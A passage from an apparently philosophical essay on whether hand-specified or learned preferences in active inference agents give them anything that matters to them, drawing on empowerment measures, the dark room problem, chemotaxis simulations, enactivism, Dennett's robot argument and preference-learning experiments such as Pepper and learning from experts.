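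Control is another candidate. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, measure an agent's "empowerment", the largest amount of information that its choice of action can carry about its next observation:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

I is the mutual information between actions and observations, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions of the agent's actions. The agent is in a T-shaped maze, here with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, and can go left, go right or visit the cue. Once it enters an arm, it stays there and observes the same thing whatever it does next.

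At the start, the agent predicts equal chances of cheese and shock whether it goes left or right, so it has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Inside an arm, its empowerment is 0 bits. After the cue, each of the three actions has a different predicted outcome, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues treat these three values as signs of intermediate, low and high agency, respectively.

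Even if empowerment measures agency well, it cannot show what matters to the agent, because it takes no account of preferences here. Swapping cheese and shock in C would leave all three numbers unchanged. An agent that always gets cheese and one that always gets shocks both score zero. The score also depends on how the designer lists the observations. Wilson and colleagues point out that a standard software version of the maze has 24 observations, and that empowerment there is at its maximum from the first step.

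They propose computing information gain or empowerment only over the kinds of observation that an agent has preferences about, so that it explores what it wants to get or avoid. C, the preference distribution, would then direct the agent's curiosity, as the argument assumes.

The objection does show that the premise is too narrow, since the scoring rule also shapes what an agent pursues. Designers choose that rule too. In the arm with the simulated user, for example, they switched off information gain for its movements. The premise should say that the preferences and the scoring rule together determine what matters, and the rest of the argument can stay as it is.

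### The dark room problem

Supporters of active inference may reply that nobody chooses the scoring rule. According to Friston's free energy principle, any system that preserves its organisation over time behaves as if it were minimising free energy and so keeping its surprise low. If avoiding surprise were enough to tell an agent what to do, designers would not need to supply anything.

The dark room problem is the standard objection to this idea. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise could walk into a dark, silent room and stay there until it starved. Suppose it can observe only darkness or light, and that outside the room each occurs at random half the time. An agent that lives outside and expects this has an average surprise of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while one that has settled in the room and learned to expect darkness has a surprise of zero.

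Friston, the computer scientist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark answered this objection in 2012. Animals do not arrive in the room without expectations, they argued. Evolution and development have given each animal a model of the life that its kind leads, and for a creature that expects to move about and feed, an empty room is a surprising place. In other words, the preference distribution is already there when the animal reaches the door. The risk of each place then depends on the animal:

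| | Risk of staying in the dark room | Risk of living outside |
|---|---|---|
| Surface animal, preferring darkness half the time | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Cave animal, preferring darkness 99% of the time | 0.01 nats | 1.61 nats |

Surprise alone would not move the surface animal, because each observation has a surprise of 0.69 nats in either place. It leaves because risk also depends on how varied the predicted observations are. An agent seeking information gain would also leave a room it already knew, but it would enter a furnace as readily as a meadow.

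The answer is convincing about animals, but it includes a point that the argument relies on. The instruction to avoid surprise applies equally to the surface animal and the cave animal, so the difference between them must come from something else. In animals it comes from evolution, development and bodily needs, while the food agent's preferences come from the person who typed in the 2 and the 0. Other artificial agents might get their preferences from learning or simulated evolution, so the dark room supports the premise about designers only for preferences that a designer wrote.

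Some supporters trace an animal's preferences to one basic expectation, that it will go on existing. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, describe this "first prior" and give hunger as an example. Falling blood sugar threatens to push an animal out of the states it must stay in to survive, and eating prevents this. The food agent's preferences have no such connection to its existence, because the program keeps running whether or not it finds food.

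### A simulated bacterium with its preference reversed

*E. coli* bacteria find food by chemotaxis. They "run" straight ahead while the concentration of food is rising and "tumble" into a new, random direction when it is falling. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) built a simple simulation of this behaviour in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*.

Their agent observes either a positive or a negative chemical gradient, depending on whether it faces the source. It has two hidden states that match these observations exactly, and it can either run or tumble. It starts with random beliefs about what its actions do and has to learn the probabilities. The researchers specified its preference as a prior that makes positive gradients more probable than negative ones.

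They wanted to know how an agent best learns a model while acting on it, so they compared agents that chose actions during learning by expected free energy, by preferences alone, by information gain alone, or at random. They trained 300 models per strategy for each length of training. They then placed each agent 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps without further learning.

Agents that had learned by expected free energy consistently finished close to the source, and they needed less training than the others. Of the agents that had learned by following preferences alone, 36% could not get even 50 units closer to the source after 4,000 steps of learning, while every agent trained in one of the other ways could. One of the agents that failed had learned a model in which tumbling was the best way to find a positive gradient, even when it was already facing one. It never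 ran, so it never got the evidence that would have corrected the model. Another agent was given a similar mistaken model but also valued information. It tumbled for about 900 steps, until tumbling gave it little new information, then tried running and learned that it worked.

Information gain helped these agents get what they preferred, but agents that sought only information had no tendency to approach the source, even though they learned more accurate models than agents that used expected free energy. To test them, the researchers had to restore the preference by making every agent choose its actions by expected free energy. This supports the premise that the preference distribution, at least within a given scoring rule, determines which outcomes count as good.

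Tschantz and colleagues also repeated some of the learning simulations with the prior reversed, so that negative gradients were probable. The agents that used preferences now ran down the gradient, away from the source, and learned most about the effects of running in that direction. The evidence is a count of the transitions the agents experienced, not the distance they covered. The prior did not affect the models learned by agents that sought only information or acted at random.

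When the preference was reversed and nothing else about the agents or their surroundings changed, expected free energy guided them away from the chemical as readily as it had guided them towards it. The chemical does nothing for the simulated bacteria, because they have no store of energy and cannot starve. Reversing the preference therefore did them no harm, which is what the argument means by having nothing at stake.

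But a preference can be easy to reverse without being derived. Suppose a geneticist rewires a living bacterium so that it swims away from sugar. Someone else's purposes now determine where it goes, as in the simulation, but this bacterium starves, so its new preference is bad for it whatever the geneticist wanted. The two cases differ in the consequences for the agent. The simulation also doesn't show whether preferences that no designer wrote are derived, and Tschantz and colleagues accept that an agent could learn its preferences or get them from evolution.

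### The enactive account of value

Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that treats the mind as continuous with life. Enactivists explain why the rewired bacterium is badly off and the reversed simulation is not. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in 2009 that an artificial agent would have its own point of view, from which things could go well or badly, if its engineers gave it two properties that organisms have. Kiverstein and colleagues, who include Froese, start from these properties.

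One is autonomy. A system is autonomous in this sense when its processes form a network in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network must also be precarious, meaning that any of its processes would run down without the rest. In a cell, for instance, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of the reactions together. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, contrast such systems with a crystal growing in a solution, which forms by itself and persists but doesn't have to keep regenerating the processes that produced it.

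The other property is adaptivity, which Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced in 2005. He noticed that a system either produces itself or doesn't, so self-production alone can't explain how life goes better or worse for an organism that is still alive. An adaptive system can tell when it is heading towards the edge of its viability and acts to turn back, as a bacterium does when it leaves a poisonous region before the poison destroys it. Poison is bad for the bacterium because of how the bacterium keeps itself going, not because an observer judges it to be bad.

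Enactivists hold that value comes from precarious self-production. The food agent has a preference distribution but does not have to keep producing itself, so no outcome is good or bad for it, and it has nothing at stake. On their view, an engineer who wanted to give it something at stake would have to build it so that it must keep producing itself.

The account is vulnerable at the step from "sugar keeps the bacterium going" to "sugar matters to the bacterium". A critic can accept the chemistry and still ask why stopping would be bad *for the bacterium*. Enactivists reply that an organism, unlike a stone, exists only as a result of what it does, so its continued existence is already its concern. People who think nothing matters without feeling will not accept this, and will say that sugar is no more salient to the bacterium than food is to the simulated agent. They can still agree that the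 bacterium meets a condition the food agent fails, because its existence depends on what it does.

### Can free energy supply the norm?

Kiverstein and colleagues accept the enactive account of meaning but think active inference can help to model it. They concede that the free energy principle alone covers too much. When two pendulum clocks on the same beam fall into step, a physicist can describe each as inferring the other's motion and minimising free energy. They call this "mere active inference". In "adaptive active inference", a system selects actions by the free energy it expects to result. Their example is the chemotaxis agent.

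They treat that agent as minimally adaptive because it uses changes in free energy as feedback. Tumbling loses value when the agent no longer learns from it, and running gains value when the agent expects it to lead to a positive gradient. Falling free energy is then a sign that things are going well, and rising free energy a sign that they are going badly. They suggest that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could be a norm intrinsic to an artificial agent.

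The agent with the reversed prior is a problem for this suggestion. It runs away from the source but follows the same imperative, and getting what it prefers also lowers its free energy. The shared imperative therefore can't explain why opposite things are good for the two agents. That difference comes from their priors, which the researchers wrote. The simulation also has no viability boundary for the agent to approach, so the agent doesn't strictly fit Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity.

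Kiverstein and colleagues partly address these points. They argue that the free energy framework needs enactivism to explain meaning, and that enactivism needs the framework's mathematics to describe agency formally. They also raise the objection that their own example, the chemotaxis agent, may model autonomy without having it, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. The agent has no material body and takes in no matter or energy to sustain itself. They report a stronger objection by Froese and Shigeru Taguchi, who argued in 2019 that meaning could not affect what an agent does in a fully deterministic simulation.

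Di Paolo and colleagues doubt that the two approaches fit together. The free energy principle, as Friston and others have formulated it, assumes that a system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in each condition no longer changes. Their main objection is that organisms keep changing which conditions are possible for them. An infant who starts to walk, for example, gains new possible states rather than returning to a fixed set that always included walking. They hold that adaptivity is incompatible with a permanent steady state because an adaptive act changes the system's tendencies.

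Di Paolo and colleagues also object to the use of Markov blankets, though they think further work might resolve this second disagreement. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside, so that the two are statistically independent once the values of the blanket are known. Theorists assume the blanket when they set up their equations, whereas an organism has to make and repair whatever separates it from its surroundings.

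Their most direct challenge to hand-specified preferences is that norms such as a potter's arise from involvement with the material. By handling clay, a potter learns what counts as well-prepared clay and comes to notice cues that used to mean nothing. The chemotaxis agent learns what running and tumbling do, but it never comes to judge gradients by a new standard.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent which balances exploration against getting what it prefers will keep moving between temporary patterns rather than settle permanently into one, and its history will affect where it goes next. They regard the steady state as an idealisation that describes a system's long-run behaviour. They say that demanding an organism satisfy the equations literally mistakes a property of the model for one of the organism.

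Di Paolo and colleagues had considered replies of this kind. They argue that if an organism's whole life were one steady state made up of smaller ones, everything it did would be statistically routine, and nobody could take up something new, such as driving. If the steady state is only an approximation that sometimes holds, the principle no longer covers all of life, and another theory is needed to explain when the approximation holds and what happens when it doesn't.

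Kiverstein and colleagues are right that a useful model doesn't have to match its object in every respect, so the clash doesn't prove that active inference could never describe an organism. But they admit that nobody had yet built the formal models their reply calls for. The chemotaxis agent switches between running and tumbling, but it is not one of those models, because its two states, two actions and prior never change.

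Another technical objection comes from Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, including Tschantz and Buckley from the chemotaxis study. In the simple systems they analysed, the principle's mathematics held only when agent and environment influenced each other symmetrically, whereas enactivists require an agent to regulate its relationship with the environment. Kiverstein and colleagues again answer that the equations are idealisations. In a later reply to comments, *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics*, the critics describe the theory they criticised as one of several technical theories within the free energy programme. Their objection therefore does little to undermine software such as the chemotaxis agent, which chooses its actions in the same way whether or not that mathematics holds.

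### Natural selection as a designer

The remaining premise is that salience is derived if a designer's purposes fixed it and the agent has nothing at stake. The best-known challenge to this premise is Dennett's argument that human purposes are written in too.

In his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", Daniel Dennett asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until then. The capsule will need energy and protection for hundreds of years, so you build a robot to carry it and look after it. You can't foresee every danger, so you design the robot to find fuel, deal with other robots and make its own plans. On the view that built-in purposes are derived, everything the robot wants is derived from your wish to survive, however clever the robot becomes.

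Dennett then turns to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described animals as "survival machines" for their genes. People have the appetites they have because those appetites helped their ancestors' genes to spread. If the robot's purposes are only derived because they come from yours, then your purposes are only derived too, because they come from your genes. Dennett accepts this conclusion and holds that human minds also lack the original intentionality that his opponents deny to machines. A person's hunger would then be much richer than the food agent's preference, but both would be derived.

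One answer is that genes and natural selection have no purposes. Derived salience requires another agent's purposes, so by definition the robot's salience is derived and human salience is not. Dennett agrees that selection has no mind or foresight, but thinks it can still make things be for something. The answer is correct about the definition. But suppose a cat walks across the designer's keyboard and happens to type the 2 and the 0 into the food agent's C. No agent's purposes lie behind the preference any more, yet it is hard to believe that food has started to matter to the food agent. So the designer's purposes can't have been the only thing stopping food from mattering to it.

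Another answer is that people can act against their genes, which suggests that an agent's interests can become independent of whatever produced it. A couple who use contraception and never have children defeat what their genes are "for", but they haven't failed by any standard of their own. Dennett can accept this, since he allows that his robot might also come to act against its owner's wishes. But the answer does little to show that agents in present-day simulations with hand-specified preferences have more than derived salience. The chemotaxis agent can misjudge how to reach a positive gradient, but its preferences can't change.

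The best answer to Dennett is that animals whose appetites ran badly against their needs tended to die before they could reproduce. The appetites that remain mostly serve the animals that have them, although a taste for sugar can do harm where sugar is plentiful. The numbers in C go through no such test. The chemotaxis agent did as well with its preference reversed, because neither version had any needs. This answer depends on the agent's present condition, not on what caused its preferences, so it also gives the right result for the cat's numbers. Dennett's robot, which has to refuel and avoid destruction, might pass this test.

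If salience requires having something at stake, the argument should conclude that an agent with nothing at stake has no salience at all, rather than derived salience. The outcome matters to the designer but not to the agent, just as the milk matters to the shopper but not to the shopping list. Defenders of artificial agents would have to show either that a preference distribution is enough without a stake, or that some artificial agents do have something at stake.

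### Recent defences of artificial agents

Wilson and colleagues, including Friston, defend something close to the view that a preference distribution is enough for agency, but they don't extend this claim to mattering. They start from a standard philosophical account on which an agent acts intentionally when its beliefs and desires cause its action. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and desires are supposed to make the world fit them. In an active inference agent, beliefs about hidden states and the preference distribution play these two roles, and an observer can trace each action back to them.

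This is a good reason to say that C works like a desire, and it makes the agent's behaviour easy to explain, but it doesn't show whose desire it is. Wilson and colleagues say that an action on behalf of someone else is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other's mental states. When a designer writes C to match what the designer wants, the agent's actions appear to be of this kind. Wilson and colleagues describe AI systems that set their own goals as a future possibility. They also advise those who govern highly capable agents to rely less on external constraints and more on influencing the agents' preferences, which would give other people a continuing say in what the agents pursue.

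Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, claim that their agent does have a stake. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, believes that consciousness began with feelings about bodily needs. His team's agent lives in a simulated world and must meet three needs to stay "alive". It cannot make up for one by oversupplying another, just as someone who avoids the flames in a burning building still has to breathe. At each moment it decides which need to prioritize, given its other needs and the opportunities around it. The team describes the agent as having its own goals and "skin in the game", since a wrong inference about its needs brings it closer to its end.

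Solms and colleagues expect critics to say that all this was programmed in. They reply, much as Dennett would, that evolution programmed human beings. They argue that it would be unreasonable to require a mechanism that no program of any kind produced, since human consciousness would fail that test too. This answers the complaint that somebody else caused the agent's preferences, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has anything to lose.

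Animals, including zebrafish, return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine, which give pleasure but no nourishment. The team proposes a similar test for its agent, using a place where a signal that used to accompany the satisfaction of a need no longer does. It predicts that the agent will return there, but does not report running the test. The agent would wrongly infer that its need was being met, while the need kept growing until the misleading signal could no longer hide it. An agent with a simulated body can be wrong about its own condition in this way, unlike the food agent, which makes no such mistake when it tapes over its lens.

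The test can't show that the agent feels anything. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a faulty sensor and no experience could pass it, and they base their argument on the mechanism instead. In their view, feeling lies in the agent's changing confidence about whether it is meeting its needs. The agent has to infer whether it is meeting them because it has no direct access to its body.

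It is harder to defend the claim that the agent has something at stake. Its designers wrote the limits beyond which it "dies" into its program, and they could remove those limits without disturbing anything else its computations depend on. A bacterium's limits are different, because the processes that make up the bacterium stop without food. A functionalist, who thinks that only a system's organisation counts and not what it is made of, can reply that a simulated limit with the same role is as good as a physical one. Solms and colleagues assume functionalism, and readers who reject it have little reason to accept that the agent can lose anything.

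They also appeal to Anil Seth, one of the three researchers behind the chemotaxis simulation, who otherwise argues that consciousness depends on biology. They quote him as allowing that robots with physical bodies could need energy and structural integrity in a way that amounts to real, though non-biological, self-regulation. That concession applies to a machine that stops working when its battery runs flat or its parts wear out, but the Cape Town agent's needs exist only in a simulated world.

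## Preferences learned from experience or from demonstrations

An agent can learn its preferences from its own experience or from recordings of an expert at work, instead of having a designer write them. Mazzaglia and colleagues list both methods alongside the hand-specified kinds. If the problem with the food agent is that a person chose the 2 and the 0, an agent that learns its own numbers might avoid it.

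### Counting outcomes

Most learning in active inference does not change the agent's preferences. *pymdp* (2022), a paper on a Python library for building active inference agents, uses "learning" for updates to the likelihood, the transitions and the initial beliefs. Even "reward learning" usually leaves the agent's preferences over observations fixed. As Da Costa and colleagues explain, the agent learns which states produce the observations it already prefers. For example, a rat that finds out which arm of a maze holds the cheese learns about the maze, while its preference for cheese stays the same.

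Preference learning applies the same technique to C. The agent has a probability distribution over possible preference distributions instead of a single fixed one. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which needs only one positive number per outcome. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, a paper on a similar library, describes each number as essentially a count of how often its category has occurred. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* explains that the Dirichlet is chosen because updating a Dirichlet prior with observed categories gives another Dirichlet distribution, so learning amounts to counting.

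If $c_i$ is the count for outcome i and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has just observed it, then

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \alpha\, n_i \qquad\qquad P^*(o_i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where α is a learning rate and P* is the average of the preference distributions that the agent considers possible. Suppose an agent on a frozen lake starts with a count of 1 for each of three outcomes, α is 1, and its first ten observations are seven holes, two patches of plain ice and one Frisbee.

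| Outcome | Starting count | Times observed | New count | Preferred probability before | Preferred probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Ice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Frisbee | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The agent began indifferent and now prefers holes to Frisbees by ln(8/2), or 1.39 nats. The calculation ignores what a hole is or does, so any outcome that occurred seven times would have gained the same preference.

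The starting counts determine how fast this happens. If they had been 10 each, the same ten observations would have left the preferred probabilities at 0.43, 0.30 and 0.28, with a gap of only 0.44 nats between hole and Frisbee. A learning rate of 0.1 with starting counts of 1 gives the same result. Even flat starting counts therefore influence the agent's preferences, because the larger they are, the more experience the agent needs to form a firm preference.

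### How a learned preference feeds itself

Once the agent acts on its new preferences, its actions affect what it observes next. Suppose it can obtain any of the three outcomes with certainty, the policy precision γ is 1, and it ignores any information it might gain about its own preferences. The risk of each policy is then the negative log of the preferred probability of its outcome, so the softmax gives the policy that same probability. After the ten observations above, the agent chooses a hole with probability 0.62, and doing so adds another hole to the count.

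This process is a Pólya urn, in which a coloured ball is repeatedly drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. From starting counts of 1, 1 and 1, there are 66 possible totals after ten choices, all equally probable. An agent is as likely to collect seven holes, two patches of ice and one Frisbee as seven Frisbees, two patches of ice and one hole, so two agents with identical code can develop opposite preferences by chance. If γ is 2, the agent with seven holes chooses a hole next with probability 0.83, and for any γ above 1 an agent eventually chooses only one outcome.

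Preferences can shape learning indirectly even when the learning rule doesn't include them. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), a simulated agent with bodily needs learns its likelihood from experience. An agent that concentrates on relieving one need visits a narrower range of bodily states, so its beliefs about other states change little. When the agent also learns its preferences, this narrower range affects them too.

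### Hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers

Sajid and colleagues also tested preference learning in their FrozenLake study. They gave the agent flat counts of 1 for preferences and 5 for the likelihood, and switched on preference learning and likelihood learning separately and then together.

In 15 simulations with likelihood learning alone, the agent had no preferences and no way to acquire them, and it explored. Its first path never revisited a square, and its later paths differed from the earlier ones.

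Sajid and colleagues simulated preference learning alone 10 times for each of two kinds of outcome, and the agent stopped being neutral. Some agents came to prefer the hole after repeatedly falling into it, and others came to prefer the Frisbee after repeatedly reaching it. Sajid and colleagues describe the agent as observing its own behaviour and concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". An agent can't leave a hole, so after a fall it observes the same thing at every remaining step, and its count for that observation keeps rising.

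The preferences here are over the score the agent receives, which can be positive, neutral or negative. The hole-seeking agents had therefore learned to prefer the negative score. The designers' label "negative" did not influence this preference, because all three scores started with the same count.

In the third experiment, the agent learned both its likelihood and its preferences. At first every location was attractive because the agent could learn something there. After five episodes it had stopped exploring and went straight to its preferred ending. (The paper calls that ending the hole in one paragraph and the goal in the next.) The agent also learned time-dependent preferences, for ordinary ice in the first three steps and for the final destination after that, because it had met them in that order.

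An agent that seeks out holes would be a failure by the usual standards of the frozen lake, but Sajid and colleagues count it as a success. On their account, an active inference agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. They also argue that it makes sense for an agent to prefer the outcomes it finds it can achieve, because these support its viability in its environment. The frozen lake simulation doesn't test this argument, since falling into a hole deprives the agent of nothing it needs and the next episode puts it back on the ice.

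### Pepper and the grey walls

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended the counting rule to agents that see images. They called the method Pepper, for preference learning. The agent first trains a neural network to model its surroundings, and the researchers then freeze the network so that any later change in behaviour comes from the preferences. After that, each episode has two steps:

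1. The agent acts, choosing by expected free energy with its current preferences, and stores what it encounters.
2. When the episode is over, it adds what it stored to its counts, and the new preferences guide the next episode.

Counts start at 1, and the agent can keep them either for its hidden states or for a reward signal. The researchers ran each version with 10 random seeds for 50 episodes on a 16 by 16 frozen lake. The agent started from a new position each time. The layout of the lake either never changed (0% volatility) or changed every 40 steps (25%), 20 steps (50%), 10 steps (75%) or 1 step (100%).

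Exploration was measured by the Hausdorff distance between the agent's paths in different episodes, which is the greatest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other. An agent that repeats its path scores low. On the unchanging lake, agents with state preferences kept to a small area and grew steadily more confident that they preferred it. They explored most at 50% volatility, because the changing map kept producing states they hadn't met before. When the layout changed at every step, they stopped exploring again, developed a preference for two locations, and headed directly for one or the other regardless of the map.

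Some of this comes from the scoring rule, since agents without preference learning also explored more as the lake became more changeable and there was more to find out. The effect of learning is clearest in the return to routine at 100%.

Counting rewards gave weaker results. Most tiles on the map were neutral, so the agents' counts leaned towards neutral, though some agents came to prefer the sub-goal tiles the researchers had added. The researchers concluded that preferences lead to distinct behaviour only if the agent has a rich enough set of categories to count, and that future users of Pepper should supply a suitable set.

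Their other test used a small three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles and grey walls. The agent saw a 32 by 32 pixel image and received a value of 1 on red and 2 on green. In the version where the floor kept changing, the agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls. An agent that started an episode beside a wall stayed there. The researchers say this happened because the counts for grey walls rose quickly, the room had few possible configurations, and the agent's model accurately predicted what it would see.

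This is close to the dark room problem. An animal's expectations send it back outside, but an agent with flat counts has no such expectations to draw it away from the wall. Removing some of the accumulated counts produced Pepper agents that explored consistently, but someone has to decide how much to remove.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues say that Pepper transfers the choice of what is preferred from the environment's designer to the agent. They warn that dropping the reward takes away the designer's "only clear communication channel" for controlling behaviour or setting a goal. They advise against using Pepper where control matters, for example in autonomous vehicles. If it were used there, they add, the agent would have to acquire precise preferences under supervision.

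Researchers have been slow to take up this line of work. In late 2025, Torresan and colleagues wrote that how to specify preferences had still received "hardly any attention". The more practical work has focused on learning preferences from demonstrations by someone who already does the task well.

### Learning preferences from an expert

Behavioural cloning trains an agent on demonstrations by having it copy the expert's action in each situation, without any notion of preference. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from the expert's behaviour a reward function that the expert seems to be maximising, then trains the agent on that reward. The advantage, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that an agent that knows the expert's objective can predict what the expert would do in situations that no demonstration covered.

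In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) developed an active inference method for learning preferences from expert demonstrations. They used the MountainCar benchmark to show a weakness of hand-specified goals. A car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of one slope, which it can do only by first backing up the opposite slope to gain speed. A preference centred on the flag, which they call a global preference, penalises backing up. The agent needs a local preference about where to go next from its current state.

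Their agent learns one from recordings of experts. A neural network trains on 5,000 pairs of successive observations and estimates $\tilde p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)$, the probability that an expert who observes $o_t$ will observe $o_{t+1}$ next. The reward for each step is then

$$R_t = \ln \tilde p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t) + \text{information gain}$$

and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises it. Simplified to two directions, if experts at the bottom of the valley back away from the flag 90 times in 100, the first term gives −0.11 for backing away and −2.30 for driving towards the flag. The principle is the same as in the counting rule, except that the agent counts what happened to somebody else.

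Shin and colleagues ran each condition 50 times on control tasks. On MountainCar, agents with a hand-specified preference for the flag learned very little, while those with the learned preference succeeded. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, agents with a hand-specified preference also learned, but more slowly. The information-gain term made no significant difference overall and seemed to slow early learning on CartPole. Their agents scored better on both tasks, and needed fewer episodes, than maximum entropy, an established inverse reinforcement learning method. Behavioural cloning did about as well as their agents on MountainCar and better on CartPole. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple and the learning process was unstable.

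They also say that their method solves the problem that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The method does produce a single answer, but it does so by treating everything the expert usually does as preferred. In MountainCar, the expert wants to reach the flag and backs away only because the engine is weak. With a stronger engine, the shortest route would be straight up, but the learned preference would still reward the car for reversing.

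The 2026 paper on inverse reinforcement learning proposes letting the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates, so that it can resolve this ambiguity with as few demonstrations as possible. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough. For example, an expert who drives straight uphill in a powerful car but reverses first in a weak one reveals that reversing was only a means of getting up the hill.

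### Learning from five demonstrations and one's own successes

In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) train robot agents to learn preferences from both demonstrations and their own experience. The agents get only five recorded expert episodes per task. One part of each agent's model predicts how the world will change, and another predicts the states that a successful attempt would pass through. The second part trains only on successful attempts, first the expert's and later also the agent's own. Several routes can lead to the same goal, so the agent keeps a mixture of predicted routes instead of averaging them into one that may not work.

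When the agent plans, it compares the reward it expects from its imagined movement, $r^o$, with the reward it expects on the preferred route, $r^p$, and calls the difference the preference regret:

$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \text{a small bonus for uncertain states}$$

Without the bonus, if the preferred route has an expected reward of 0.8, a movement with an expected reward of 0.3 scores −0.2, and one that matches the preferred route scores 0.8. If the expert was poor and the preferred route has an expected reward of only 0.3, a movement with an expected reward of 0.8 scores 1.3, so the agent has a reason to outdo the expert. The preferences therefore guide the agent, but the task reward can outweigh them.

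The team tested the method on 32 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or sliding a plate, with four training runs each. It succeeded at least 94% of the time on 24 of them. Its worst result was 8%, on inserting a peg from the side, where every other method also did badly. The advantage was smaller on two real robot arms. One arm picked up blocks in 89% of attempts, against 81% for the best alternative. The other reached its target in 34%, against 29%, a gap well within the variation between runs.

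### Does learning make salience original?

Of the four meanings of "derived", learning bears most obviously on the one about origin. In the FrozenLake study, nobody decided that any particular agent should seek holes. The designers wrote the same code for the hole-seekers and the Frisbee-seekers, and they couldn't have told from that code which preference an agent would develop, because that depended on the agent's own history on the ice. If a preference is derived when somebody else chose its content, these preferences aren't derived.

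One reply is that the designers made the choice a step earlier, when they wrote the learning rule, the starting counts and the outcome categories. Each of these can determine what the agent learns to prefer. If the Frisbee has a starting count of 100 and the other outcomes have 1 each, its preferred probability after the ten observations in the worked example is 0.90, although seven of those observations were holes. As the starting counts grow without limit, the learned preference approaches a hand-specified one. If the designers merge hole and ice into one category, "no Frisbee", the agent can't learn to prefer holes to ice.

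The learning rule matters even more. If each observation instead added one count to every outcome the agent did *not* observe, the same ten observations would give preferred probabilities of 0.17 for the hole, 0.39 for ice and 0.43 for the Frisbee. The agent would have learned to avoid the outcome it had observed most often. Changing one line of code would reverse its preferences, much as reversing one prior made the simulated bacteria move the other way.

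But this reply shows only that designers are part of the preference's origin, which didn't stop the cola from mattering to the surgeon's patient.

The same facts better support an argument from proper functions. On Millikan's account, a learned preference gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, as the sea otter's taste for urchins does. Researchers introduced the counting rule to show that agents can behave consistently without a reward. A preference for holes therefore has the function of getting the agent to whatever it has met most often, but that function comes from the researchers' purpose, so the preference is still derived, though indirectly. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks, as the Swampman case suggests, that an agent's history may not settle what matters to it.

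It is harder to answer the objection that an observation can be familiar to an agent without mattering to it, and this objection doesn't depend on who wrote the code. The formalism separates an agent's forecast from its preferences, but learning preferences by counting past observations merges the two, since one would use the same counts to make a forecast.

The food agent, for example, had a preferred probability of 0.88 for food. Written as counts with a total of 10, that is 8.8 for food and 1.2 for no food. If the agent then learns from experience and finds nothing for eight days, the count for no food becomes the larger one. After 30 days without food, the preferred probability of food is 0.22, so the agent prefers having no food. By contrast, a person who has a headache every day doesn't come to want headaches.

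A defender of learned preferences can raise the starting counts. If they total 40 instead of 10, the preference for food barely survives the month. But then the part of the preference that the agent didn't learn is protecting it. The food agent's designer supplies that part, as evolution does in an animal.

Sajid and colleagues sketch the better defence when they link achievable outcomes to viability. Creatures die in conditions that don't suit them, so the conditions a living creature has met most often are mostly ones it can live in. Familiarity would then be a rough guide to what is good for it. This is plausible for animals, though the guide can mislead even them, and the Pepper paper mentions kleptomania as a preference that conflicts with a person's other goals. The simulated agents lack this link between familiarity and viability because no condition can kill them, and their counts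 rise as fast in a hole as beside a Frisbee.

Learning preferences from demonstrations isn't a fault in itself, but the preferences can still depend on rewards that people specified. Shin and colleagues took their experts from a public collection of reinforcement learning agents, so the preferences derive from the rewards that the benchmark designers wrote. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the task reward, which people set, determines which of the agent's attempts count as successes. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, argue that the preferences of a system that serves a user needn't mirror the user's, since a good tutor will make a student struggle for the sake of later benefit. They still judge the system's preferences by whether it acts in the user's interests.

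| Preference | Someone else caused it | Someone else's interest sets its standard | Agent cannot revise it | Nothing happens to the agent if it goes unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-lake agent: holes | Only through the rule, counts and categories | Disputed | Further experience can change it | Yes |
| Simulated car: the expert's next position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot arm: states on a successful route | Yes | Yes | Its own successes can change it | Yes |

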